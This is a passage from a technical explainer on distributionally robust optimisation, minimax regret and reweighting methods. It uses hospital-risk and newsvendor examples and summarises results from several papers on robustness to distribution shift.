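Hence p_old = 0.4 − 2δ and p_young = 0.2 + 2δ for a radius δ of up to 0.05. At a radius of 0.025, the model predicts 35% for the old group and 25% for the young group. At 0.05 and above, it predicts 30% for everyone. The average prediction stays at 30% because the penalty does not apply to the intercept.

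Whether this improves calibration depends on how the relationship between age and disease changes.

| Disease rates in the target (younger, older) | Calibration error of 20% and 40% | Calibration error of 25% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40% (no change) | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 25%, 35% (weaker relationship) | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 10%, 50% (stronger relationship) | 0.01 | 0.0225 |

Moderation helps if age is less informative in the target than in the source. This can happen when the new hospital records age less accurately, because random errors in an input weaken its relationship with the outcome. The tests in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* perturb the inputs at random and leave the outcomes unchanged, so they cover this favourable case. If the relationship becomes stronger, moderation worsens calibration. If the disease becomes more or less common at every age, shrinking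 the coefficient does not correct the predictions, since their average remains the source rate.

Small samples are another reason to moderate predicted probabilities. A logistic regression fitted to few cases tends to have coefficients that are too large, which pushes its probabilities too close to 0 and 1 even in the source. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) compared ordinary, regularised and robust logistic regression on several small datasets, with training and test cases drawn from the same data. On a breast cancer dataset, the average of the worst log losses was 20.3 for the ordinary version, 1.3 with a standard penalty and 0.9 for the robust version. A log loss of 20 means that the model gave the actual outcome a probability of about two in a billion. Such confident mistakes became rarer, but the standard penalty alone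 achieved most of the improvement. Accuracy rose by much less, from 94.4% to 95.8%.

Their robust version also allows outcomes to change, at a cost κ that reflects how much the analyst trusts the recorded labels. This adds a second penalty, on cases the model classifies correctly with high confidence, which also makes the predictions less extreme.

If the radius is too large, the model's predictions no longer distinguish between cases. In a simulation with ten inputs and 100 training cases, the coefficients were close to zero for every radius of 0.1 or more. The model had no intercept, so it gave every case a probability of about 50% and had a log loss of log 2, or 0.69. For a disease that affects 5% of patients, predicting 50% would overstate the average risk tenfold. With an unpenalised intercept, the same amount of shrinkage would give everyone a prediction of 5%, which is calibrated in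 the source population but does not help decide whom to treat.

In another simulation, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that accuracy improved with the radius until the ball was about large enough to contain the true source distribution with high confidence, then fell. For 95% confidence, the necessary radius was about 0.2 with 10 training cases, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. These radii correct for sampling error. With 1,000 cases, there is little overconfidence left to remove. A larger radius, chosen to protect against a shift, then improves calibration only if the shift weakens the relationships the model has learned.

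## When the worst population is only the noisiest one

As before, the expected squared error of a model f in a population Q is the sum of avoidable error and noise that no model with the same inputs can reduce,

E_Q[(f(X) − Y)²] = E_Q[(f(X) − h(X))²] + E_Q[h(X)(1 − h(X))],

where h(X) is the true probability of the outcome given the inputs in Q. In a single population the noise is a constant, so the model with the lowest loss is also the closest to the truth. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, point out that this no longer holds in DRO, because noise differs between populations and helps to determine which of them is worst.

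This is why, in the earlier example with every mix of ages, DRO could predict 45% for younger patients, whose true risk was 20%. The older patients, whose risk was 40%, had the highest loss and so set the worst case, even though all of that loss was noise that no model could reduce.

A model that uses age can tell those two groups apart. But when patients with the same inputs have different risks in different populations, a better fit in one population means a worse fit in another, and DRO may fit the noisiest one exactly. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens when the populations have the same mix of inputs and the noise in the noisiest population is at least as large as the noise in any other plus the mean squared difference between the two populations' true functions. No model can have a worst-case loss below the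 noise in the noisiest population. That population's true function reaches this minimum, because its loss there equals the noise and, by the condition, its loss in every other population is no higher.

At hospital A, 20% of younger patients and 40% of older patients fall ill, compared with 10% and 50% at hospital B. The noise is 0.20 at A and 0.17 at B, and the mean squared difference between their probabilities is 0.01, so the hospitals meet the condition, which is why DRO returned the model for A. For yes-or-no outcomes, the noise depends only on the probabilities. For a numerical outcome, such as the cost of a stay, the noise can take any value whatever the average, so one hospital with erratic costs could determine the model for all the others.

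### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to judge the model in each population by its regret instead of its loss. The analyst solves

min over f of max over Q in U of { E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − min over g of E_Q[ℓ(g(X), Y)] },

where g ranges over the same models as f. If these include the true function for Q, the subtracted term is the noise in Q.

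In the single-number example, subtracting the noise q(1 − q) leaves a regret of (p − q)² for a prediction of p at an outcome rate of q. Over the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, this regret is largest at whichever end is further from p, so the prediction that minimises the worst-case regret is the midpoint, 0.25.

| Prediction | Regret at a rate of 0.1 | Regret at a rate of 0.4 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
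| 0.2 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 (minimax regret) | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.2625 |
| 0.4 (DRO) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 |

Log loss gives a slightly lower answer, 0.24, because it penalises errors near zero more heavily. At hospitals A and B, if the two age groups are equally large, the minimax regret model predicts 15% for younger patients and 45% for older ones. Its regret is 0.0025 at both hospitals, whereas DRO has a regret of zero at A and 0.01 at B.

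The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 extends further above the training rate of 0.2 than below it, but a chi-square ball around the training data contains an interval of rates centred on 0.2, as long as that interval does not reach zero. Minimax regret therefore returns the ERM prediction at every such radius. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove a similar result for Wasserstein balls that limit the average squared distance. ERM has the lowest worst-case regret at every radius if the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity, and strictly convex in the decision, as when predicting the mean of a numerical outcome. For other smooth losses with a unique ERM solution, the regret-optimal decision stays very close to ERM when the radius is small, while the DRO decision typically moves away in proportion to the radius.

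### An example for each method

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two populations and a model that may predict only 0.3 or 0.6. The outcome is always 0.1 in the first population, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the second.

| Prediction | Loss, constant outcome | Loss, coin toss | Regret, constant outcome | Regret, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
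| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO predicts 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for a prediction of 0.3. Of that 0.26, 0.25 is noise from the coin toss. Predicting 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the loss on the coin toss by 0.03 but adds 0.21 of avoidable loss in the first population. Minimax regret predicts 0.3, with a worst regret of 0.03. The two methods would still differ if any prediction were allowed. DRO would predict 0.5, the mean of the coin toss, with a regret of 0.16 in the first population. Minimax regret would still predict 0.3, with a regret of 0.04 in both populations.

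Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where they consider DRO the better choice. It has three models, and a small number ε sets the third model's loss in the first population. The figures below are for ε = 0.01.

| Model | Loss in population 1 | Loss in population 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.50** |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | **0.51** | 0.51 |

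Minimax regret selects model 2, which is better than model 3 by 0.01 in the first population and worse by 0.50 in the second. This happens because model 1 performs far better in the first population than either of the other models. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting can cause this in practice. A model that has memorised the data from one hospital appears to have almost no loss there, so every reasonable model appears to have a large regret.

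### Gain over a null model

An analyst can use one fixed null model as the benchmark for every population, instead of the best model for each. In 2015, Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced this approach for linear regression, maximising the smallest gain across populations over a model that always predicts zero. If the analyst has first subtracted the average outcome, the gain is the variance that the model explains.

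Subtracting the null model's loss also removes the noise, because the noise adds equally to both models' losses. In the single-number example, if the null model always predicts c, the difference in loss is (p − q)² − (c − q)². Choosing p to minimise the largest difference over all q in the interval gives the point in the interval closest to c.

| Objective | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Gain over always predicting 0 | 0.1 |
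| Gain over always predicting 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain over always predicting 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Squared error (DRO) | 0.4 |
| Regret | 0.25 |

When distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) maximises the smallest gain over a null model, the worst population is the one where the null model is hardest to beat, so the prediction moves towards the null model. A null model that always predicts 50% has a squared error of 0.25 in every population, so maximising the smallest gain over it is equivalent to DRO under squared error. For readmissions, the source population's overall rate seems a more sensible benchmark, but the result then depends on a rate that may not apply in the target population.

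Freni and colleagues compare squared error, gain over predicting zero, and regret as objectives for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their main method grows the trees as usual, then recomputes each tree's prediction in each of its final regions to minimise the largest value of the chosen objective over the training populations. In a simulation with three equally noisy populations, using this method with squared error reduced the worst population's error from 24.9 for an ordinary forest to 16.8. The lowest possible value was 16.6. The average squared error rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

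They also prove that a limit on regret in each training population holds for all mixtures of these populations. A mixture has a single benchmark model, whose loss is at least the weighted average of the losses of separate benchmarks for each component. The regret in a mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the regrets in its components, and cannot exceed the largest of them. As in group DRO, checking the known groups is enough.

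In a test on real data, Freni and colleagues divided the 25 largest counties in the California housing dataset into five geographic blocks. They trained on four blocks and recorded the highest squared error among the five counties in the remaining block.

| Held-out block | Ordinary forest | Worst squared error | Worst gain over zero | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.269 | **1.180** | 2.295 | 1.452 |
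| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.485 | **0.403** |
| III | 0.765 | **0.586** | 1.683 | 0.946 |
| IV | 0.785 | **0.758** | 1.004 | 0.839 |
| V | 0.508 | **0.490** | 1.063 | 0.546 |

The forest trained to minimise the worst squared error was best in four blocks. The one trained to minimise regret was best in the second block, but did worse than the ordinary forest in the other four. The gain objective did badly in most blocks because it pulls predictions towards zero.

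The test measured the highest squared error, so its results count against regret only for users who care about that error. They do not show which forest came closest to the best achievable model in each county. Concentrating on hard populations can still help, however. Some counties, including San Francisco and Marin, were hard to predict whichever county supplied the training data. If high-loss counties in the training data resemble high-loss counties elsewhere, a model that concentrates on them may learn something useful about the worst test county.

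### Linear regression with a Wasserstein ball

The examples so far use populations chosen to make DRO look bad or good. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, ask how much regret each method can have in general. They study linear regression under squared error with p inputs and m numerical outcomes. Both inputs and outcomes may differ in any way between the source and target populations, provided that the root mean square distance between the populations is at most ε.

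Some problems are harder than others for every method. Nietert and Kuhn measure this difficulty by a condition number κ, defined so that for small ε the lowest achievable worst-case regret is approximately κε². For a single outcome, their formula becomes

κ = 1 + ‖β‖² + σ²/v,

where β contains the true coefficients, σ² is the mean squared residual, and v is the mean square of the inputs in the direction where they vary least. The 1 comes from moving the outcomes, and the other two terms from moving the inputs. With several outcomes, the last two terms become the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the coefficients and the residuals in the same way.

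An earlier example had two uncorrelated, standardised inputs with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.08 and an RMSE of 0.40. Ignoring the intercept, κ is 1 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 1.17. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.98, with everything else unchanged, v would be 0.02 and κ would be about 9. Noise cancels when two models are compared on the same population, but it still affects regret because, where the inputs hardly vary, a small shift can turn noise into an apparent relationship and change the best coefficients considerably.

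Nietert and Kuhn compare four methods. The fourth, spectral-norm regularisation, is new. It adds ε² times the squared spectral norm of the coefficient matrix to the average squared error. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. For a single outcome this factor is the length of β, so the method is ridge regression with a penalty of ε². The table gives the largest possible regret, up to constant factors, over all problems with a condition number of at most κ, for κ ≥ 2.

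| Method | Largest regret | Best possible rate? |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | unlimited | no |
| DRO | (√min(p, m) · κ + √(mκ)) ε² | only with few noisy outcomes |
| Minimax regret | κε² | yes |
| Spectral-norm regularisation | κε² | yes |

ERM's error can grow without limit even when the source and target populations are close. In one example, the outcome in the target is always zero and the only input has a standard deviation of 0.1. In the source, the input has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the outcome is exactly 100 times the input. The distance between these populations is about 0.14. ERM learns a coefficient of 100, so its expected squared error in the target is 100² × 0.01 = 100, whereas always predicting zero would make no error. The error would be larger still if the input varied less in the source while the outcome varied by the same amount. DRO avoids this because it penalises large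 coefficients.

Such a failure can happen only when the shift is large compared with the variation in some input. If ε is at most a quarter of √v, all four methods are within a constant factor of κε². A hospital can reduce the danger by removing inputs that hardly vary in its data.

DRO also achieves the best rate for larger shifts if the residuals have a low effective rank. The effective rank is roughly the number of outcomes with substantial independent noise. It equals the total variance of the residuals divided by their variance in the noisiest direction, so it is 1 for a single outcome and at most m for m outcomes. In this setting, DRO's regret is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible when a model predicts one outcome, such as readmission. When a model predicts 100 outcomes from at least 100 inputs, DRO's regret could be about ten times the best possible, again up to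 a constant. Nietert and Kuhn prove this by constructing problems in which independent noise in many outcomes determines the worst-case loss, and DRO minimises that loss only by inflating the coefficient on one input.

The simulations use equal numbers of inputs and outcomes, from 10 to 200 of each. Each outcome equals the corresponding input plus noise, except the first, which has no noise. The source data understate the first input by a factor that grows with the number of outcomes. With the true radius, DRO's regret grew roughly with the square root of the dimension, while regret did not grow under minimax regret or spectral-norm regularisation. The formulas for unlimited data give a regret of 7.6 for ERM and 0.003 for spectral-norm regularisation at 200 outcomes.

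However, the ranking depends on the radius. With 200 outcomes, spectral-norm regularisation was best for radii below the true one, minimax regret was best for most larger radii, and ERM was best when the radius was very large. At twenty times the true radius, spectral-norm regularisation shrinks every coefficient to a third of its correct value and has a regret of about 89.

Nietert and Kuhn also predicted hourly data volumes at up to 268 Czech institutions from packet counts, after halving one of the counts in the training data. Minimax regret and spectral-norm regularisation again did better than DRO and ERM as the number of outcomes grew, but by a smaller margin than in the simulations. The data are real, but the shift is artificial and resembles the one in the simulations. They caution that the ranking may not hold in every setting.

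### Measuring avoidable error by corrections

An analyst can also estimate avoidable error without knowing the noise. Suppose an opponent proposes a correction u(X) to the model's prediction. The correction reduces the squared error in population Q by

E_Q[(Y − f(X))²] − E_Q[(Y − f(X) − u(X))²] = E_Q[2(Y − f(X))u(X) − u(X)²].

The noise appears in both terms on the left and cancels. If the opponent can propose the difference between f and the best allowed model for Q, and corrections cannot go beyond the allowed models, the largest possible reduction is the regret. Hastings and colleagues call this largest reduction a moment violation, after the statistical method of moments, and train a model to minimise it in the worst population. For squared error, this gives the same solution as minimax regret.

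In one simulation, half the groups followed the curve x² with a lot of noise and the other half followed x² + 1 with very little. A model that could not distinguish the groups had to compromise. DRO stayed near the lower, noisy curve, while minimax regret and the moment method fell about halfway between the two curves.

They also trained neural networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs, with and without added noise. The table shows how far, in percentage points, accuracy in the worst group fell below that group's benchmark.

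| Method | Standard data | Noisy data | Training time, standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 10.0 | 28.9 | 4.8 hours |
| Minimax regret | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 hours |
| Moment method | 13.3 | 10.0 | 7.5 hours |

On the standard data, minimax regret had no advantage over DRO, and the moment method did slightly worse. On the noisy data, however, DRO fell 28.9 points short for blond men, while the other two methods never fell more than 10.0 points short in any group. Average accuracy on the noisy data was similar for all three, at 71% to 74%.

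The term −u(X)² stops the opponent from proposing very large corrections. If limits on u replace this term, the objective becomes multiaccuracy error, which measures whether the average prediction matches the average outcome across many subgroups. Hastings and colleagues can trade distance from the true probabilities against multiaccuracy by changing the term's weight. Multiaccuracy is related to calibration but does not guarantee it. If a group consists of two equal halves with risks of 10% and 50%, a model that swaps the two predictions still has the correct average of 30%. Multiaccuracy would reveal the mistake only if the subgroups separated the halves.

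### What regret costs

Minimax regret requires knowing the lowest achievable loss in every population in the set. When the groups are known, this usually means first training a separate model for each one, which took longer than the robust training itself in the CelebA test. Agarwal and Zhang note that their algorithm's computing time grows in proportion to the number of populations. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that for losses made up of several linear pieces, even computing the worst-case regret of a given decision over a Wasserstein ball can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The worst-case loss can still be computed efficiently for the same problems.

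The benchmark also has to be accurate. If a hospital contributes only 200 patients, a flexible model can fit them almost perfectly and make the achievable loss look far too low. The hospital then appears to have a large regret and gets too much weight. A benchmark model that is too simple overstates the achievable loss and hides avoidable error. Measuring the benchmark's loss on held-out patients helps, but the estimate remains noisy for small groups. An analyst could instead subtract an estimate of each population's entropy, but entropy is also hard to estimate from few patients.

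Nobody can estimate the achievable loss at a hospital from its own data if it has contributed no outcomes. The estimate has to come from the assumptions that define the uncertainty set, for example that the hospital is a mixture of known ones.

Minimax regret also allows a higher worst-case loss than DRO, 0.2625 compared with 0.24 in the single-number example. Fiechtner and Blanchet show the same trade-off in profit with a newsvendor problem. Newspapers cost 0.1 and sell for 2, and expected demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Using a Wasserstein ball with a radius of 10, they computed expected profits in the worst and best populations in the ball.

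| Method | Order | Worst-case profit | Best-case profit | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | **167.57** | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | **206.39** | **3.07** |

Minimax regret lowers the guaranteed profit by about 1 unit and the largest regret by more than 5. Since unsold papers cost little, most newsvendors would probably accept this, but one who needs a profit of 167 to pay the rent would not. A hospital with a fixed budget for readmissions may also care more about the total cost in a bad year than about how much of it a better model could have avoided.

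### Regret and calibration

If the models are flexible enough to include the true probabilities, the regret in a population Q under a proper loss is

regret = calibration error + (refinement − H(Q)),

where H(Q) is the lowest achievable loss in Q. Refinement cannot be lower than H(Q), so the calibration error is at most the regret. A model with a worst-case regret of R therefore has a calibration error of at most R in every population in the set, and minimax regret makes this limit as low as possible.

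DRO provides only the weaker limit V − H(Q), where V is its worst-case loss. This limit is loosest where outcomes are most predictable, which is where DRO tends to be most wrong. In the single-number example, regret equals calibration error because the model makes only one prediction. Minimax regret reduces the largest calibration error from DRO's 0.09 to 0.0225, so the predicted probability is off by at most 0.15 instead of 0.30.

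Minimax regret also corrects DRO's neglect of easy groups under covariate shift. In the example with every mix of ages, predicting 45% instead of 20% for younger patients gives a regret of 0.25² = 0.0625 in a population made up only of them, while the correct probabilities give zero regret in every population. Only the correct predictions therefore minimise the worst-case regret, provided that the set includes the populations where errors would show up.

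Under conditional shift, minimax regret limits miscalibration but does not remove it. It predicts a risk of 15% for younger patients and 45% for older ones, which gives a calibration error of 0.0025 at both hospital A and hospital B. Predicting 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, but because it ignores age, it has a regret of 0.01 at A and 0.04 at B. An analyst who wants only calibration would prefer this uniform prediction. But for a user who treats patients with a risk above 35%, it leaves all the older patients untreated, while the minimax regret predictions lead to the right decision for every age group at both hospitals.

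The limit on calibration error also depends on the models being flexible enough. In the example with only two allowed predictions, predicting 0.3 has zero regret in the population where the outcome is always 0.1, even though it is three times too high, because the only alternative is worse. With a restricted model, the limit rises by the difference between the best allowed loss and H(Q), so zero regret means only that no other allowed model would have done better.

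## Why worst-case training can return the ordinary model

DRO and ERM gave different predictions in most of the examples so far, but when used to train classifiers they often produce almost the same model, even if the uncertainty set is large. One reason is that counting errors hides most of what DRO changes. Another is that DRO has nothing to trade off when the model is large enough to fit every training case. Both reasons involve how the algorithms reweight the data.

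### The group DRO algorithm

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. An algorithm could look for the worst group at every step and train only on that one, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts its attention gradually. It gives each group g a weight q_g, with the weights summing to 1, and repeats three steps:

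1. Compute the current model's average loss ℓ_g in each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(ηℓ_g), then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Change the model's parameters by a small gradient step that reduces Σ q_g ℓ_g.

The number η sets how fast the weights change. With large datasets, each round uses only a few randomly drawn cases, so the losses are noisy estimates.

If the two hospitals with outcome rates of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally large, a model without inputs predicts 0.4 under ERM, with squared errors of 0.18 and 0.30. With equal starting weights and η = 1, the second step changes the weights to 0.47 and 0.53. The weighted loss is now lowest at a prediction of 0.418, so the third step moves the prediction slightly above 0.4. The second hospital keeps gaining weight until the prediction reaches 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The prediction stays there only if the weights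 are one third and two thirds, because 0.5 minimises the weighted loss only at those weights.

The weights can overshoot these values and circle around them, so Sagawa and colleagues state their guarantee for the average of all the models visited during training. If the loss is convex, the gap between this average's worst-case loss and the lowest possible one shrinks like T^(−1/2) after T steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound on this gap also grows with the number of groups. The running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

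Training with a divergence ball works in much the same way. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) shows that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the average of the individual cases' gradients, weighted by the worst-case weights. An algorithm can therefore draw hard cases more often and otherwise train as usual.

### Ordinary training on reweighted data

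With a flexible model and a convex uncertainty set, DRO returns the best predictor for the least favourable distribution. If the set consists of reweightings of the training data, ERM with the right weights can therefore return the same model. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this also holds for restricted models, such as straight lines, if the loss is convex and the models and the populations each form a convex, compact set.

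So in the convex case, DRO amounts to choosing weights. But nobody knows the right weights before solving the DRO problem, and common guesses can be wrong. One popular guess is to give every group the same total weight. The two hospitals already have equal weights, so here that would return the ERM prediction of 0.4.

The equivalence can fail for neural networks because their losses are not convex. A simple version of Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has two cases and three models. The first model has a loss of 0.6 on both cases. The second has a loss of 0 on the first case and 1 on the second, and the third has the reverse. DRO selects the first model because its worst-case loss is the lowest. But however the cases are weighted, one of the other two models has an average loss of at most 0.5, so weighted ERM never selects the first.

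### When only the number of errors counts

Suppose users care only about how often a classifier's yes-or-no answer is wrong. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the worst-case error rate over a divergence ball then ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate.

The loss of each case is now 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. To raise the average loss, an opponent will shift weight from the right answers to the wrong ones. Giving some wrong answers more weight than others gains nothing, since they all have the same loss, and uses at least as much of the radius as weighting them equally. The opponent can therefore give all the wrong answers one weight and all the right answers another, so the worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its error rate e.

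For a chi-square ball with (1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ, the worst-case error is

e + √(ρ · e(1 − e)),

until it reaches 1. With ρ = 0.25, a classifier that is wrong for 10% of the training population has a worst-case error of 25%, and one that is wrong for 20% has a worst-case error of 40%. The formula rises with e, so the classifier with the fewest errors in training also has the lowest worst-case error. An analyst who tunes a model by its worst-case error will pick the same settings as one who uses the ordinary error.

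This ranking is strict only when the worst-case error is below 100%. Under CVaR with α = 0.1, for example, every classifier that is wrong at least 10% of the time has a worst-case error of 100%, so DRO ranks them equally. All errors must also have the same loss. If a false negative has a loss of five and a false positive a loss of three, the loss takes three values, including zero for a correct prediction, and the worst case depends on the kind of error as well as the number.

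The most important condition is that the opponent can reweight individual cases. Suppose two classifiers are both wrong 10% of the time, but one spreads its errors evenly and the other makes all of them in a group that contains a fifth of the patients. Both have the same worst-case error over any given divergence ball. Under group DRO, the second classifier does worse because it is wrong for half of that group.

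### Same decisions, different probabilities

Classifier training usually minimises a smooth loss such as log loss, because the error count jumps as the parameters change. Hu and colleagues show that much of the result still holds for smooth losses. With unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a divergence with a differentiable φ, DRO leads to the same decisions as ERM if users say "yes" whenever the predicted probability is above 50%.

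Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose 30% of the patients with certain inputs fall ill, but DRO predicts more than 50% for them. This can be the best prediction only if the opponent has given ill patients much more weight than healthy ones. But a prediction above 50% has a lower loss for ill patients than for healthy ones, so the opponent could raise the average loss by shifting some weight back to the healthy. This would also make the weights more even, so the new population would still be in the ball. The original weights were therefore not the worst case, which means the opponent can push a prediction up to 50% but no further.

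The probabilities themselves can change a lot. For a Kullback–Leibler ball, Hu and colleagues give the worst-case weights, which are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ is a positive number that gets smaller as the radius grows. Under log loss, an ill patient with a predicted risk of p has a weight proportional to p^(−1/γ), and a healthy one (1 − p)^(−1/γ). If the true risk is q, the odds of illness in the reweighted population are

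q/(1 − q) × (p/(1 − p))^(−1/γ).

The DRO prediction has to match these odds, since it is the best prediction for the reweighted population. Setting them equal to p/(1 − p) and solving gives

DRO odds = (true odds)^(γ/(1 + γ)).

In the disease example, where 20% of younger people and 40% of older people are ill, a radius of about 0.027 corresponds to γ = 1. DRO then takes the square root of the odds, so it predicts 33% for younger people instead of 20%, and 45% for older people instead of 40%. Neither prediction crosses 50%, so a study that counted errors at that threshold would find no difference between DRO and ERM. But a hospital that treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 25% would treat only the older people under ERM, and everyone under DRO.

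Squaring the odds would recover the true probabilities. So with a flexible model and plenty of data, this kind of DRO learns exactly what ERM learns, but its predictions are less confident.

### A steeper loss

With limited data or a restricted model, such as a straight line, the decisions can differ too. The opponent's weights depend only on the size of each loss, and larger losses never get smaller weights, so Hu and colleagues can construct a new loss whose slope is the old slope multiplied by the weight. They show that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with this steeper loss. For linear models with a convex loss, such a point is the best solution to both problems.

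In the example with γ = 1, the steeper loss is 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For an outcome that the model gave a 1% chance, the log loss is 4.6 and the steeper loss is 100. A few outliers or mislabelled cases can then dominate the fit. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good. They accept that it can provide real protection when users measure performance with the same loss as in training, as they often do for numerical outcomes. This also applies to predicted probabilities if users judge them by squared error or log loss. But a steeper loss is not proper in general, so the protected model is less well calibrated in the source.

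Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using a Kullback–Leibler ball with a radius of 0.5. DRO had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight, and again on four of them after Hu and colleagues merged some of the classes. The largest gap was on letter recognition with the letters merged into two classes, where DRO's error rate was 28.0% and ERM's was 17.5%. By their theorem, DRO therefore also had a higher worst-case error over the ball used in training.

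They propose to let the opponent reweight only whole groups, such as classes or subcategories of classes, within a divergence limit. With a chi-square limit ρ that is not too large, the worst-case error becomes the ordinary error plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the error rates across groups. This rewards classifiers that do about equally well in every group. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the method had a lower worst-case error over such reweightings than ERM. For example, when the class proportions in the letter-recognition dataset could change, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the unrestricted ball and 22.5% for the restricted one. The restricted method's ordinary error was 19.3%, higher than ERM's 14.3%. The comparison favours the restricted method, because its training objective and the test use the same set of populations.

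When the groups are unknown, *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) assumes that they are simple, for example that they depend on the background of a photograph. The opponent may then use only weights that a simple function of the data can produce. Such a function cannot pick out individual mislabelled cases, since these have nothing simple in common.

### When the model fits every training case

A large neural network often has many more parameters than training cases and can reduce its loss on every case to almost zero. If the loss is zero on every case, any weighted average of the losses is also zero, so the model is optimal for ERM and for every form of DRO that reweights the data. This alone does not make the methods equivalent, because many different models fit the training data perfectly and can disagree about new cases. DRO might still find a better one than ERM does.

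*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that worst-case training often ends at the same model as ordinary training (ERM). The result covers every algorithm that gives each training case a weight at each step and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The weights may change in any way between steps. These algorithms include group DRO, CVaR, the chi-square ball, fixed weights and ERM itself.

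The argument is easiest to see for linear regression with more inputs than cases. With squared error, case i has the inputs xᵢ, the outcome yᵢ and the weight qᵢ. A gradient step with step size s changes the coefficients β to

β − s · Σ qᵢ (β·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each step changes β by a sum of multiples of the vectors x₁, …, xₙ. The weights affect the multiples but cannot add a new direction, so after any number of steps, β equals its starting value plus some combination of these n vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, exactly one such β fits all n outcomes. Any algorithm in the class whose training error goes to zero must converge to that β, whatever weights it used.

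For instance, suppose there are three yes-or-no inputs and two children in the training data. The first child has features 1 and 3, so x₁ = (1, 0, 1), and returned to hospital. The second has features 2 and 3, so x₂ = (0, 1, 1), and did not. If training starts from zero, the coefficients always have the form ax₁ + bx₂ = (a, b, a + b). Fitting both outcomes requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0, so a = 2/3 and b = −1/3, and the coefficients are (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). A new child with features 1 and 2 gets a prediction of 1/3. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) also fit both outcomes and would predict 1 for the new child, but reweighting cannot produce them. The analyst would have to change the starting point or the data.

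Zhai and colleagues also prove that the training error goes to zero if the steps are small enough and the weights settle at positive values. The weights in group DRO should settle, because a group with zero loss has its weight multiplied by exp(0) = 1. This guarantee does not cover CVaR, which can give some cases no weight, but the conclusion still holds whenever the error reaches zero. To check the result, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1. ERM, group DRO and fixed weights that balanced the two digits all converged to the same coefficients.

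The result extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared error. Their parameters hardly change during training, so they behave almost like linear models. For any new case within a bounded region, the eventual difference between the ERM and reweighted predictions shrinks as the network gets wider, at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that networks in actual use may not be wide enough for this approximation to hold.

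### Classification with log loss

Log loss never reaches zero, so even after a linear classifier gets every training case right, training can always reduce the loss further by making the coefficients larger, and they grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues show that the direction of the coefficients still converges if the weights on the training cases settle at positive values and the cases are linearly independent. Whatever those values are, the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training case.

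A rough calculation explains why. Let m be a case's margin, the size of the model's score in favour of the correct answer. When m is large, log loss is close to e^(−m), and giving the case a weight of w changes this to

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. This fixed amount matters less as the margins grow, but it may take very long to become negligible. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the margins grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

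A loss that falls more slowly avoids the problem. If the loss is m^(−k), where m is the margin, a weight of w is equivalent to dividing the margin by w^(1/k), and this factor stays the same as the margin grows. Zhai and colleagues suggest such losses as one way to make reweighting useful, citing work in which the weights do influence the final direction.

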